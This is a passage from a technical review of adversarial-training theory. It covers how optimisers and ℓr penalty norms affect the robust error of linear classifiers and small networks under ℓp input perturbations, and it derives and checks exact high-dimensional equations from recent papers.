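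For example, the weights (0, 1) give the training point x = (3, 1) a score of 3 × 0 + 1 = 1 with an ℓ1 norm of 1, while the weights (1/3, 0) give it the same score with an ℓ1 norm of 1/3. Yet (0, 1) corresponds to a KKT point of the diagonal network, because when u₁ and v₁ are both zero, the derivatives with respect to them are also zero. After any small change in u₁, there is a better solution nearby. Gradient descent from nonzero parameters is therefore unlikely to settle at such a point, but this has not been proved. Tsilivis and colleagues believe that existing techniques for diagonal networks could supply a proof when the data are robustly separable.

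### Experiments with linear classifiers

To test whether these preferences affect results on new inputs, Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent, gradient descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network. They used 512 features, ℓ∞ attacks and between 64 and 1,024 training points. For each training set, they first ran coordinate descent without an attack to estimate ε*, the largest attack budget at which the data are separable. They then trained with all three methods at budgets below ε*, usually until the loss reached 0.001, and tested each resulting model on about 262,000 new points at the same budget.

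When the teacher and inputs were both dense and Gaussian, the three models generalised about equally well without an attack. The gap of more than 20 points between gradient descent and the other two, mentioned earlier, appeared only under attack and with few training points. All three classified every attacked training point correctly, so the gap is in robust test error.

The generalisation bounds did not predict this result because they compare the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the teacher, and the ratio of these norms can be very different in a classifier trained on few points. With 64 training points and no attack during training, gradient descent gives a combination of the 64 inputs. The entries of this combination are roughly Gaussian, so its ℓ1 norm is about 18 times its ℓ2 norm. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm has at most 64 nonzero weights, so its ℓ1 norm is at most 8 times its ℓ2 norm.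 An ℓ∞ attack therefore shifts the sparser classifier's score by less than half as much, relative to the typical score on Gaussian inputs. This probably explains much of the difference in robust error.

When the teacher had only about four nonzero weights and the inputs were dense, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already performed better without an attack. Training and testing with an attack budget of ε*/4 increased their advantage. With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent could fail to beat gradient descent even under attack, as the bounds suggested.

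The optimiser with the lower robust error was sometimes less accurate on clean inputs. With a dense teacher, dense inputs and a training budget of ε*/2, coordinate descent had the smaller robust generalisation gap, but gradient descent had the smaller clean one.

### Why the optimiser matters most at moderate budgets

The advantage of coordinate descent grew as the budget increased from zero to ε*/4. It shrank once the budget passed some larger value. At ε* the two optimisers must have the same solutions because, as Tsilivis and colleagues proved, every classifier that separates the attacked data is then a max-margin solution for every ℓr norm.

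This is because the largest robust margin at ε* is zero, so any classifier that separates the attacked points has a robust margin of exactly zero, whichever norm we use to measure the weights. As ε approaches ε*, γ goes to zero and λ = ε/γ goes to infinity, so the dual norm of the attack outweighs the optimiser's norm and the solutions approach each other. Li and colleagues had already noted that, for gradient descent under ℓ∞ attacks, the classifier approaches the one with the largest ℓ∞ distance from the training points.

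A larger budget magnifies the damage that weights with a large dual norm cause in testing, but it also leads every optimiser to reduce that norm in training. At small budgets, the solutions still differ, so the choice of optimiser matters more as ε grows. Close to ε*, the solutions differ little, so the choice matters less. In the example with x = (3, 1), gradient and coordinate descent already agree at a budget of 1, although ε* is 3.

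ε* depends on the training set and usually shrinks as data are added, so the same budget can be moderate for one training set and impossible for another.

### When a penalty can stand in for the optimiser

Theorists often use the minimiser of a loss with an explicit penalty to predict what an optimiser would find without one. On robustly separable data, as the strength of an ℓr penalty goes to zero, the minimiser approaches the direction with the largest robust margin relative to the ℓr norm. Steepest descent for the ℓr norm, without a penalty, converges to the same direction. The prediction is exact only if the data are separable and training continues for long enough.

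Li and colleagues showed what happens when the budget exceeds ε*. With the exponential loss, an attack multiplies the loss of every training point by the same factor, e to the power of ε‖w‖_p*. Taking the logarithm, we see that adversarial training minimises

log L(w) + ε‖w‖_p*,

where L is now the average loss on clean data. For budgets above ε*, this has a single finite minimiser ŵ. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by L shows that ŵ also minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖_p* with λ = εL(ŵ). Adversarial training is then ordinary training with an explicit penalty in the dual norm of the attack. Gradient descent and coordinate descent reach the same weights if both converge, so a penalty in the optimiser's norm would describe an effect that isn't there.

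Training must be long because the weights grow slowly. The smallest worst-case margin and log(1/L) can differ by up to log n, where n is the number of training points, and this difference becomes negligible only when the weights are large. With a constant step size, the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so the norm of the weights grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T. For gradient descent under general ℓp attacks, Li and colleagues proved that the error in the direction shrinks at least as fast as log n/log T. With 1,000 training points, and ignoring constants, this bound reaches 0.1 only after 10³⁰ steps.

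Adversarial training can converge faster than plain training. For ℓ2 attacks, Li and colleagues obtained an error of about 1/√T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/log T for plain training. They set the attack budget just below ε*, and closer to it for longer runs. The worst-case margins then grow slowly, so the gradient shrinks less and the weights become larger in the same number of steps.

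Dividing each step by the current loss also keeps the steps from shrinking. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* that gradient descent with such steps converges at the rate log n/T for attack norms of order above 1 and at most 2. In the same example, log n/T falls to 0.1 after about 70 steps. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, improves the rate to log n/T² for these attacks and gives log n/T for finite orders above 2. Their result does not cover ℓ∞ attacks.

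Tsilivis and colleagues used steps of this kind in their linear experiments. Even so, a loss of 0.001 guarantees worst-case margins of only about 7, and the discrepancy of log n can reach a similar size with 1,000 points. Their classifiers may therefore have been some distance from the theoretical limits, although the optimisers already differed clearly.

People often stop adversarial training early to avoid robust overfitting. An early-stopped model has not reached its maximum margin, so a penalty of positive strength is a more natural comparison than one that goes to zero, although early stopping and the penalty need not give the same weights.

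### The path of stochastic gradient descent

The max-margin results describe where training ends. In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derived exact formulas for the whole path of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks, with each step using one new training point. As the number of features and the number of steps grow in proportion, the random learning curve approaches a deterministic one given by a system of differential equations. The formulas cover both regression and logistic classification, with inputs drawn from two Gaussian classes whose variance differs across directions.

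For linear regression with a single Gaussian class, Sabelli proved that the adversarial risk behaves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a varying learning rate and a varying ℓ2 penalty. We can see where both come from by differentiating the formula for adversarial risk given by Javanmard and colleagues. Let S be the standard risk, measured here without dividing by the dimension. Half the gradient of the adversarial risk is

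(1 + 0.8ε‖w‖₂/√S) × half the gradient of S + (ε² + 0.8ε√S/‖w‖₂)w.

The first factor multiplies the learning rate, and the second term has the form of a ridge penalty. When predictions are poor relative to the size of the weights, the penalty is strong and the effective learning rate is close to normal. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises. The penalty and the effective learning rate both depend on a single ratio, ‖w‖₂/√S, which Sabelli identified as the key quantity for the dynamics.

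If this ratio converges, the weights converge to the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty is the limit of the effective penalty. The ℓ2 preference comes from the attack rather than from a choice between interpolating solutions, because every step uses new data and there is no fixed training set to interpolate.

In ordinary least squares without label noise, some constant learning rates bring the weights steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli proved that no constant rate guarantees this under an ℓ2 attack. This is probably because the attack leaves a positive error on individual points even at the best weights, so the random steps don't shrink to zero there.

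### Optimisers for neural networks

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks under ℓ∞ attacks. They would have preferred coordinate descent, which suits these attacks in linear models, but it was hard to run at large budgets. It also changes only one weight at a time, which made it too slow for large models.

The first networks had one hidden layer and no bias terms, which are constants that a network adds to its neurons' inputs. They were trained to tell 2s from 7s on random subsets of MNIST. Without an attack, the choice of optimiser made little difference. At ε = 0.2, gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent averaged 4.11 percentage points higher on the test images over three runs. It also avoided the robust overfitting that appeared with gradient descent.

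In a linear model, sign descent keeps the ℓ∞ norm of the weights small, which helps against ℓ1 attacks, so we would expect it to do worse than gradient descent against ℓ∞ attacks. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can affect robustness, but it does not support the claim that optimisers rank the same way in networks as in linear models.

The order reversed in convolutional networks with bias terms trained to recognise all ten digits, where gradient descent generalised better than sign descent. Its lead tended to be larger with less data or a larger perturbation budget. Gradient descent needed a very different learning rate from sign descent, 0.1 compared with 0.0001. In the hardest cases, Tsilivis and colleagues compared the networks at a training loss of 0.1 instead of 0.001 because they found it difficult to train them further. Differences in how well each optimiser trained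 may therefore account for part of the gap.

Bias terms also make these networks non-homogeneous, and most existing theory covers homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the solutions that optimisers tend to find in non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood.

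*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the linear results to steepest flow in any norm on homogeneous networks trained without attacks. It defined a smooth version of the margin by dividing log(1/L) by the appropriate power of the parameters' norm, where L is the total exponential loss. Once L is below 1, which means that the network classifies every training point correctly, this smooth margin never decreases. Any limiting direction of the parameters is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the optimiser's norm. The theorem covers ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, as long as they have no bias terms or skip connections.

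Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, analysed two optimisers that people use for large models. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by an estimate of that gradient's usual size, so all parameters move by similar amounts, much as in sign descent. They proved that Adam favours a large margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm of the parameters. Muon, which changes whole weight matrices at a time, favours a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. Both results concern KKT points and assume that the learning rate decreases suitably and that the parameters' direction converges to one with a positive margin.

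The result for Adam also depends on omitting the small constant that the algorithm normally adds to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work that kept the constant found a preference for the ℓ2 norm, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates and Adam behaves like gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi omitted it because it is usually negligible throughout a real training run.

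Neither of these papers proves anything about adversarial training. If the result for Adam extended to adversarial training of a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attacks, the final weights would minimise ‖w‖∞ + λ‖w‖₁ subject to the ordinary margin constraints. The ‖w‖∞ term, which comes from Adam, would favour spreading the weights evenly over the features, and only the ‖w‖₁ term, which comes from the attack, would favour the sparse weights that limit the attack's effect.

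## Exact equations for any penalty norm (2024–2026)

The exact formulas of 2020–2022 kept the penalty norm fixed, and the results on optimisers compare norms mainly at the end of training on separable data. Vilucchio and colleagues removed both restrictions by deriving the exact errors of adversarial training for almost any pairing of an ℓp attack with an ℓr penalty, at any sample ratio. Their paper first appeared in October 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in April 2026.

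### The model and the size of the budget

The data come from the teacher model described earlier. The teacher's weights have mean square ρ, and the label noise has standard deviation τ. The learner minimises

the sum over i of g(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩/√d − ε‖w‖_p*/√d) + λ(|w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r),

where g is any convex loss that never increases with the margin, such as the logistic or hinge loss. The penalty order r can be any number from 1 upwards. The theory also covers other convex penalties that add up one term per weight, such as a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2. The attack can have any order p above 1, including infinity. This excludes only ℓ1 attacks, whose dual norm is the largest weight rather than a sum over weights.

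In the proportional limit, three summary statistics of the learned weights ŵ converge to constants:

m = ⟨w⋆, ŵ⟩/d, q = ‖ŵ‖₂²/d, P = (|ŵ₁|^p* + … + |ŵ_d|^p*)/d.

The first is the overlap with the teacher, the second is the mean square of the weights, and the third measures their size in the dual norm of the attack. For an ℓ∞ attack, p* is 1 and P is the average magnitude of a weight.

The dual norm is ‖ŵ‖_p* = (dP)^(1/p*), so the attack lowers a margin by ε d^(1/p* − 1/2) P^(1/p*). For the attack to stay comparable with the scores as d grows, the budget ε must be of order d^(1/2 − 1/p*). For ℓ∞ attacks this is 1/√d, as before. The condition printed in the 2026 paper has d^(1/p*) on the wrong side of the fraction and would let an ℓ∞ budget grow with d. It is convenient to work with the rescaled budget

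ε̃ = ε d^(1/p* − 1/2).

With 1,000 features, a rescaled ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 lets the attacker move each feature, which has a standard deviation of 1, by about 0.006.

### Clean and boundary error

Take a new input x and consider two numbers, the teacher's score with its noise, s, and the learned score, t = ⟨ŵ, x⟩/√d. Both are sums of Gaussian numbers, so they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances are ρ + τ² and q, and their covariance is m. The errors therefore depend on the correlation

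c = m/√((ρ + τ²)q).

Without label noise, c is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the teacher.

A clean error occurs when s and t have opposite signs. Two Gaussian numbers with correlation c behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions separated by the angle arccos c. The signs of the projections differ when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with that same angle. Since the point is equally likely to lie in any direction, the wedges have a total probability of

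clean error = arccos(c)/π.

A boundary error occurs when the classifier is right but the margin yt is smaller than the attack's effect, ε̃P^(1/p*). We can measure margins in units of √q, the standard deviation of t. The vulnerable band then runs from 0 to

b = ε̃P^(1/p*)/√q.

Suppose t lies v standard deviations above zero. In units of its own standard deviation, the teacher's noisy score then has mean cv and standard deviation √(1 − c²), so the label is positive with probability Φ(cv/√(1 − c²)). Inputs with negative t contribute the same amount by symmetry. Adding up over the band gives

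boundary error = 2 × the integral from 0 to b of φ(v) Φ(cv/√(1 − c²)) dv,

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. For a narrow band this is slightly more than 0.4b.

For an ℓ2 attack, P equals q, so b equals ε̃ for every classifier and robust error depends only on c. For an ℓ∞ attack, b also depends on the ratio P/√q = ‖ŵ‖₁/(√d‖ŵ‖₂), which is at most 1 and is smaller for sparse weights.

With b fixed, better alignment with the teacher (larger c) lowers clean error but slightly raises boundary error, because more inputs near the decision boundary are classified correctly and can be flipped by the attack. For example, with Gaussian weights and ε̃ = 0.2 under an ℓ∞ attack, raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers clean error from 20.5% to 14.4% and raises boundary error from 6.9% to 7.2%. Robust error, the sum of the two, always falls as c increases with b fixed. The paper's formulas are correct,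 but one of its remarks reverses the directions in which clean error and boundary error change.

### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Classifiers with the same clean error can differ in robustness. Suppose ρ = 1, there is no label noise, and three classifiers each have a cosine of 0.8 with the teacher. Each has a clean error of arccos(0.8)/π, or 20.5%. The attack is ℓ∞ with a rescaled budget of 0.2.

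| Learned weights | P/√q | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian distribution | 0.80 | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian teacher's weights, moved towards zero by 1.05 | 0.41 | 3.4% | 23.9% |
| One tenth nonzero, all of equal magnitude | 0.32 | 2.6% | 23.1% |

The first classifier could be a Gaussian teacher plus independent noise on every weight. The second starts from the same kind of teacher, moves each weight 1.05 closer to zero, and sets it to zero if it would change sign. This leaves 29% of the weights nonzero. When the teacher is Gaussian, the second classifier has the smallest ratio of ℓ1 norm to ℓ2 norm of any classifier with a cosine of 0.8, so 3.4% is the lowest possible boundary error at that accuracy.

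With a Gaussian teacher, the third classifier, which gives equal magnitudes to a tenth of the weights, can reach a cosine of only about 0.65. To reach 0.8, it needs a sparser teacher, such as one with equal weights on about 16% of the features, and its own tenth must be among those features.

A penalty can therefore reduce robust error by bringing the weights closer to the teacher or by making them sparser. To see how much a given norm does each, we need the values of m, q and P after training.

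### The proximal operator

The equations for these values use the Moreau envelope, which the 2020 analyses also needed, and a companion function. For a convex function f and a positive number V, the envelope at ω is

the minimum over z of (z − ω)²/(2V) + f(z),

and the proximal operator at ω is the z that attains this minimum. It is a compromise between staying at ω and moving to where f is lower. The larger V is, the cheaper it is to move. The slope of the envelope is (ω − z)/V, so the envelope also records how far the proximal operator moves its input.

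For f(z) = λz², the proximal operator divides ω by 1 + 2λV. For f(z) = λ|z|, it moves ω towards zero by λV, stopping if it reaches zero. This is called soft thresholding.

The hinge loss under attack is a third example. Suppose the attack lowers the margin by 0.2, so the loss is zero only for margins of at least 1.2, and let V = 0.5. A margin of 0.4 moves up by 0.5, to 0.9. A margin of 1 moves only to 1.2, where the loss reaches zero. A margin of 1.5 stays where it is.

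### From the attack to an extra penalty

Like Taheri and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues treat the size of the dual norm as a separate unknown, here P. They enforce its definition with a multiplier P̂. For an ℓ∞ attack, the problem becomes

minimise over w and P, maximise over P̂: the sum of g(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩/√d − ε̃P) + λ(|w₁|^r + … + |w_d|^r) + P̂(‖w‖₁ − dP).

A larger P can only raise the loss, so requiring P to be at least ‖w‖₁/d is enough, and P̂ is then never negative. The objective is jointly convex in w and P and linear in P̂, so the minimum and maximum can be swapped.

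With P and P̂ held fixed, the attack shifts every margin by the same constant, ε̃P, and adds P̂‖w‖₁ to whatever penalty the designer chose. The result is an ordinary training problem with a modified loss and penalty. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, had already used Gordon's theorem to solve such problems for general convex losses and penalties.

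Their theorem describes the whole distribution of the learned weights and scores. Each training score behaves like the score of a new input after applying a proximal operator for the loss. Each learned weight behaves like a noisy copy of the teacher's weight, shrunk by a proximal operator for the penalty. For large finite n, the probability that a sufficiently smooth function of the weights, scaled by 1/√d, differs from its predicted value by more than a small δ is at most (C/δ²)e^(−cnδ⁴), for some constants c and C.

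### The self-consistent equations

The equations link m, q, P and a fourth number, V, to their counterparts m̂, q̂, P̂ and V̂. Half of the equations describe the scores of the training points, and the other half describe the weights.

For the scores, let t be Gaussian with variance q, like the score of a new input. Given t, the teacher's score has mean ω = mt/q and variance ρ − m²/q. The label y is then +1 or −1 with probability

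Z₀ = Φ(yω/√(ρ + τ² − m²/q)).

Let z be the score after training has acted on the point, which minimises

(z − t)²/(2V) + g(yz − ε̃P^(1/p*)),

and let f = (z − t)/V be the pull that the loss exerts. Write E for the average over t and y. Then

m̂ = α E[f × ∂ log Z₀/∂ω],

q̂ = α E[f²],

V̂ = −α E[∂f/∂t],

P̂ = (αε̃/p*) P^(1/p* − 1) E[yf].

The first equation measures how well the pull agrees with the information the label gives about the teacher. The second measures the noise in the pull, and the third measures how quickly the pull weakens as the score grows.

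The fourth equation gives the strength of the penalty that comes from the attack. The product yf is the steepness of the loss at the trained point, so for an ℓ∞ attack, P̂ is αε̃ times the average steepness. P̂ shrinks as the model becomes confident on its training points, an effect Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014.

For the weights, let ξ be a standard Gaussian number and define

u = (m̂w⋆ + √q̂ ξ)/V̂,

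where w⋆ now stands for a single weight of the teacher. The corresponding learned weight ŵ is the z that minimises

(V̂/2)(z − u)² + λ|z|^r + P̂|z|^p*.

Averaging over w⋆ and ξ completes the system:

m = E[w⋆ŵ], q = E[ŵ²], P = E[|ŵ|^p*], V = E[ξŵ]/√q̂.

The order r of the penalty appears only in the second half. Changing the norm therefore changes one term in a minimisation over a single number. The norm still affects the first half indirectly, because different weights produce different scores.

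Vilucchio and colleagues write the second half differently. They average over w⋆ first, using the function Z_w(γ, Λ), which is the average of e^(−Λw⋆²/2 + γw⋆) over the teacher's weights. A comparison with the theorem of Loureiro and colleagues shows that the second argument of Z_w, printed as m̂/√q̂, should be m̂²/q̂, and that the formula for ŵ is missing hats. The equation for P̂ also has a factor of p* that should be 1/p*, but this makes no difference for ℓ∞ attacks, where p* = 1. These errors are probably only misprints, because the published curves agree with simulations.

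The 2024 version of the paper by Vilucchio and colleagues also derives the ℓp equations with the replica method from statistical physics. This method treats the training loss as the energy of a physical system and lowers the temperature until only the minimisers matter. It assumes that several copies of the system all behave alike and then lets the number of copies go to zero, so it is not a proof. The derivation is still a separate check on the algebra, and it includes the square that is missing from the main text.

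### Solving the equations

A computer can solve the equations by repeated substitution:

1. Start from a random guess for m, q, V and P.
2. Compute the four hatted numbers from the first half.
3. Put them into the second half to get new values of m, q, V and P.
4. Move only part of the way from the old values to the new ones, which is called damping and speeds up convergence.
5. Repeat until no value changes by more than 0.00001.

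The minimisations involve a single number and the averages are low-dimensional integrals, so the computing time does not depend on the number of features. To compare norms fairly, Vilucchio and colleagues repeat the procedure for different values of λ and usually keep the value that gives the lowest robust error for each norm. None of their runs took more than a day on a desktop computer.

### How an ℓ∞ attack removes small weights

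The minimisation for a single weight shows how the attack and the penalty interact. Under an ℓ∞ attack, P̂|z|^p* is P̂|z|, which has a kink at zero. With an ℓ2 penalty, the solution is

ŵ = sign(u) × max(V̂|u| − P̂, 0)/(V̂ + 2λ).

The weight is exactly zero whenever V̂|u| is at most P̂. The attack alone therefore produces sparse weights, even though the penalty is ℓ2. With an ℓ1 penalty, the solution is

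ŵ = sign(u) × max(V̂|u| − P̂ − λ, 0)/V̂.

The penalty now raises the threshold from P̂ to P̂ + λ and no longer changes the denominator. For V̂ = 1, P̂ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the two formulas give these weights:

| u | ŵ with an ℓ2 penalty | ŵ with an ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.50 |

The ℓ1 penalty removes more of the small weights and keeps more of the large ones, so the ratio P/√q is smaller. In a full solution, V̂ and P̂ would also differ between the two penalties.

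For every r above 1, the penalty λ|z|^r is flat at zero, so it adds nothing to the threshold. Penalties with r between 1 and 2 still push small weights close to zero, because their slope rises steeply near zero. Penalties with r above 2 hardly affect small weights but shrink large ones strongly, which makes the weights more even and widens the vulnerable band.

An ℓ2 attack adds the penalty P̂z², which is smooth. With ℓ2 regularisation, the solution is V̂u/(V̂ + 2λ + 2P̂), so the attack shrinks every weight by the same factor and sets none to zero.

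### A case that can be solved by hand

With the hinge loss and a very strong ℓ2 penalty, the weights are so small that every worst-case margin stays below 1. The loss then has a steepness of 1 at every training point, and its slope never changes. The first half of the equations reduces, for an ℓ∞ attack, to

m̂ = α√(2/(π(ρ + τ²))), q̂ = α, V̂ = 0, P̂ = αε̃.

When V̂ is zero, u is infinite, but the product V̂u = m̂w⋆ + √q̂ ξ stays finite. The learned weight is this product moved towards zero by αε̃ and divided by 2λ. The direct calculation for Donhauser and colleagues' experiments with a strong ℓ2 penalty gave the same soft thresholding.

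Adding a moderate ℓ1 penalty raises the threshold above αε̃, so we can see what extra sparsity does. The following values are for a Gaussian teacher with ρ = 1, no label noise, α = 1 and a rescaled test budget of 0.2:

| Threshold | Weights set to zero | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack in training) | 0% | 28.6% | 6.7% | 35.2% |
| 0.2 (attack only) | 12% | 28.7% | 6.2% | 34.8% |
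| 0.5 (attack and ℓ1 penalty) | 30% | 29.3% | 5.4% | 34.7% |
| 1.0 (attack and ℓ1 penalty) | 57% | 31.4% | 4.1% | 35.5% |

A higher threshold narrows the vulnerable band but makes the classifier less accurate, because a Gaussian teacher uses every feature. The two effects nearly cancel here, so the best ℓ1 penalty lowers robust error by less than 0.2 percentage points compared with training against the attack alone, and a stronger penalty increases it.

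In this limit, the ℓ1 penalty is more useful when data are scarce. The attack's threshold is αε̃, while the noise in each weight is √α, so the threshold becomes small relative to the noise as α falls. At α = 0.1, the attack sets only about 5% of the weights to zero, and robust error is 48.4%. An ℓ1 penalty that raises the share of zero weights to about 70% lowers robust error to 47.0%. Clean error rises from 42.1% to 43.7%, but boundary error falls from 6.3% to 3.3%.

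## Which penalty norm gives the lowest robust error (2024–2026)

The strong-penalty examples so far covered two sample ratios and one test budget, 0.2, and an ℓ1 term lowered robust error by at most 1.4 percentage points. To compare the norms more widely, Vilucchio and colleagues solved the equations numerically for the logistic loss, g(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)), with noiseless labels. In most comparisons they tuned λ separately for each norm. The teacher was presumably Gaussian, since the best order at very small budgets was close to r = 2 and a sparse teacher would favour ℓ1 even without an attack.

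### ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties under ℓ∞ attacks

In their first comparison, Vilucchio and colleagues fixed the rescaled ℓ∞ budget at ε̃ = 0.2 and varied the sample ratio α from about 0.01 to 1 for penalties of order 1, 2 and 3. To check the theoretical curves, they trained classifiers with 1,000 features on ten random datasets per point, and the results agreed. With that many features, α = 0.01 means ten training examples.

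When data are scarce, the ℓ1 penalty gives the lowest robust error because its boundary error goes to zero as α shrinks, while the boundary error under the other two penalties levels off.

They then mapped the difference in robust error between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties for budgets up to about 0.5. The ℓ1 penalty gives the lower error where the budget is large and data are scarce, and ℓ2 does elsewhere. The map's colour scale runs from 4 percentage points in favour of ℓ2 to 10 in favour of ℓ1.

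This pattern arises because an ℓ1 penalty gives up some accuracy for sparser weights and a narrower vulnerable band. The width of that band is proportional to ε̃, so sparsity helps more under a stronger attack. It also helps more when data are scarce, because clean error is then high under every penalty and there is less accuracy to lose.

### The best order can lie between 1 and 2

At α = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues computed the robust error for 50 values of the norm order r between 1 and 3 at each of ten ℓ∞ budgets. The best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew, so an intermediate norm beats both ℓ1 and ℓ2 over a range of budgets. They wrote that no other theoretical work had captured this transition.

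We can reproduce part of it by hand. With the hinge loss and a very strong penalty of order r > 1, the problem for a single weight is to minimise

−hz + αε̃|z| + λ|z|^r, where h = m̂w⋆ + √q̂ ξ.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the magnitude of the learned weight is proportional to

max(|h| − αε̃, 0)^(1/(r − 1)).

The exponent is 1 for r = 2, 2 for r = 1.5 and 3 for r = 4/3, so a lower order exaggerates the differences between large and small weights. The value of λ only rescales all the weights together, which leaves the predictions unchanged. For a Gaussian teacher with ρ = 1, no label noise and α = 1, the robust errors are:

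| Rescaled ℓ∞ budget | r = 2 | r = 1.5 | r = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34.8% | 35.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.3% | 42.1% | 42.8% |
| 0.8 | 50.0% | 47.2% | 46.6% |

The best of the three orders falls from 2 to 1.5 to 4/3 as the attack budget grows. The change is gradual because clean error is lowest at r = 2 and its curve is flat there, so lowering r slightly below 2 barely raises clean error but narrows the vulnerable band at a steady rate. Even a weak attack should therefore move the best order a little below 2, and a stronger one moves it further.

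In this limit, the best order can't reach 1, because as r approaches 1 the exponent grows without bound and the largest weight becomes far larger than all the others. An ℓ1 penalty of moderate strength keeps more of the weights, so the best order can reach 1 when the penalty strength is tuned.

### Other attacks and a fixed penalty strength

If the best penalty order is a compromise between accuracy and the dual norm of the attack, it should rise above 2 when the dual order p* does. Vilucchio and colleagues tested this at α = 0.1 with an ℓ3/2 attack, for which p* is 3. The best order moved towards 3 as the attack budget grew.

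They also tried an ℓ2 attack, for which p* is 2, and the best order was again close to p*. Both considerations favour ℓ2 here, because robust error under an ℓ2 attack depends only on the alignment with the teacher. With a Gaussian teacher and Gaussian inputs, no direction is special, and ℓ2 is the only ℓr norm that treats every direction alike.

Tuning λ for each r could create or hide some of these effects, so they repeated the ℓ∞ comparison at α = 0.1 with λ fixed at 0.0001. The best r still fell towards 1 as the budget grew. At α = 0.1, some weights fit all the labels exactly and withstand rescaled ℓ∞ budgets of up to about 3, so the data are robustly separable at the budgets tested, which were at most about 0.3. With so small a λ, the solution should be close to the classifier with the largest robust margin relative to the ℓr norm. Steepest descent in that norm converges to the same classifier,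 so when training has no explicit penalty, the best choice of optimiser should depend on the budget in the same way.

However, the same λ gives a different penalty strength for each order, because |w|, |w|² and |w|³ grow at different rates. The curves with tuned λ therefore compare the norms more fairly.

### Boundary error when data are very scarce

To explain why the boundary error vanishes only for r = 1, Vilucchio and colleagues assumed that each summary statistic behaves like a power of α when α is small. They solved the equations with ε̃ = 0.3 and λ = 0.001 and fitted the powers. The last column follows from the fits for P and q:

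| Penalty | Teacher overlap m | Mean square q | Average magnitude P | m/√q | P/√q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | α^1.08 | α^0.34 | α^0.68 | α^0.91 | α^0.51 |
| r = 2 | α^1.01 | α^1.01 | α^0.50 | α^0.50 | constant |
| r = 3 | α^0.93 | α^0.86 | α^0.43 | α^0.50 | constant |

For small α, and with ρ = 1 and no label noise, the two errors are approximately

clean error = 1/2 − (1/π) m/√q,

boundary error = 0.4 ε̃ P/√q.

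Under an ℓ1 penalty, P/√q shrinks roughly like √α, and the boundary error shrinks with it. Under the other two penalties, both tend to constants.

The exponents are numerical fits, but for r = 1 we can prove that the boundary error vanishes. Take the scores that the trained weights give to the n training points. Among all weight vectors that give those same scores, the attacked loss and the penalty depend only on ‖w‖₁, and neither falls as ‖w‖₁ grows. The trained weights therefore have the smallest ℓ1 norm that satisfies n linear equations. For Gaussian inputs, such a vector has at most n nonzero entries. A vector with n nonzero entries has an ℓ1 norm of at most √n times its ℓ2 norm, so

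P/√q = ‖ŵ‖₁/(√d‖ŵ‖₂) ≤ √(n/d) = √α.

The fitted exponent of 0.51 is close to this limit of 0.5. With ten training points, 1,000 features and ε̃ = 0.2, the boundary error is at most about 0.8%.

With an ℓ2 penalty, only the attack removes weights, and it does so when |V̂u| is below P̂. The noise in V̂u has standard deviation √q̂, and the equations for P̂ and q̂ give

P̂/√q̂ = ε̃√α × E[yf]/√(E[f²]) ≤ ε̃√α,

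because the average of a quantity is never larger than the square root of its average square. At α = 0.01 and ε̃ = 0.2, the threshold is at most 0.02 standard deviations, and the attack removes fewer than 2% of the weights. As α goes to zero, it removes none, and the weights become Gaussian with P/√q = 0.80. The boundary error then tends to 6.3%. An ℓ3 penalty makes the weights more even, with a ratio of 0.92, and the limit rises to 7.3%.

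Sparsity makes the boundary error vanish, but this does not happen with other dual norms. Under an ℓ2 attack, for example, the vulnerable band has a fixed width, so the boundary error stays positive no matter how little data there is.

The ℓ1 penalty produces sparse weights, but they overlap much less with the teacher. When α falls by a factor of ten, the cosine between the weights and the teacher falls by a factor of about 3 under an ℓ2 penalty and about 8 under an ℓ1 penalty. A rough calculation explains the difference. With few data, each learned weight is mostly noise, and its correlation with the teacher's weight is proportional to √α, so the exponent of α is 0.50 for the ℓ2 penalty. The ℓ1 penalty also discards all but a fraction α of the features, which multiplies the cosine by nearly another factor of √α. The exponent is 0.91 instead of 1, probably because the ℓ1 penalty tends to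 keep the features with the largest weights.

### How much the ℓ1 advantage is worth

As α goes to zero with ε̃ = 0.2, robust error tends to 50% under an ℓ1 penalty, 56.3% under ℓ2 and 57.3% under ℓ3. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 also has a robust error of 50%, so in this limit the ℓ1 classifier does no better than that baseline and the ℓ2 classifier does worse.

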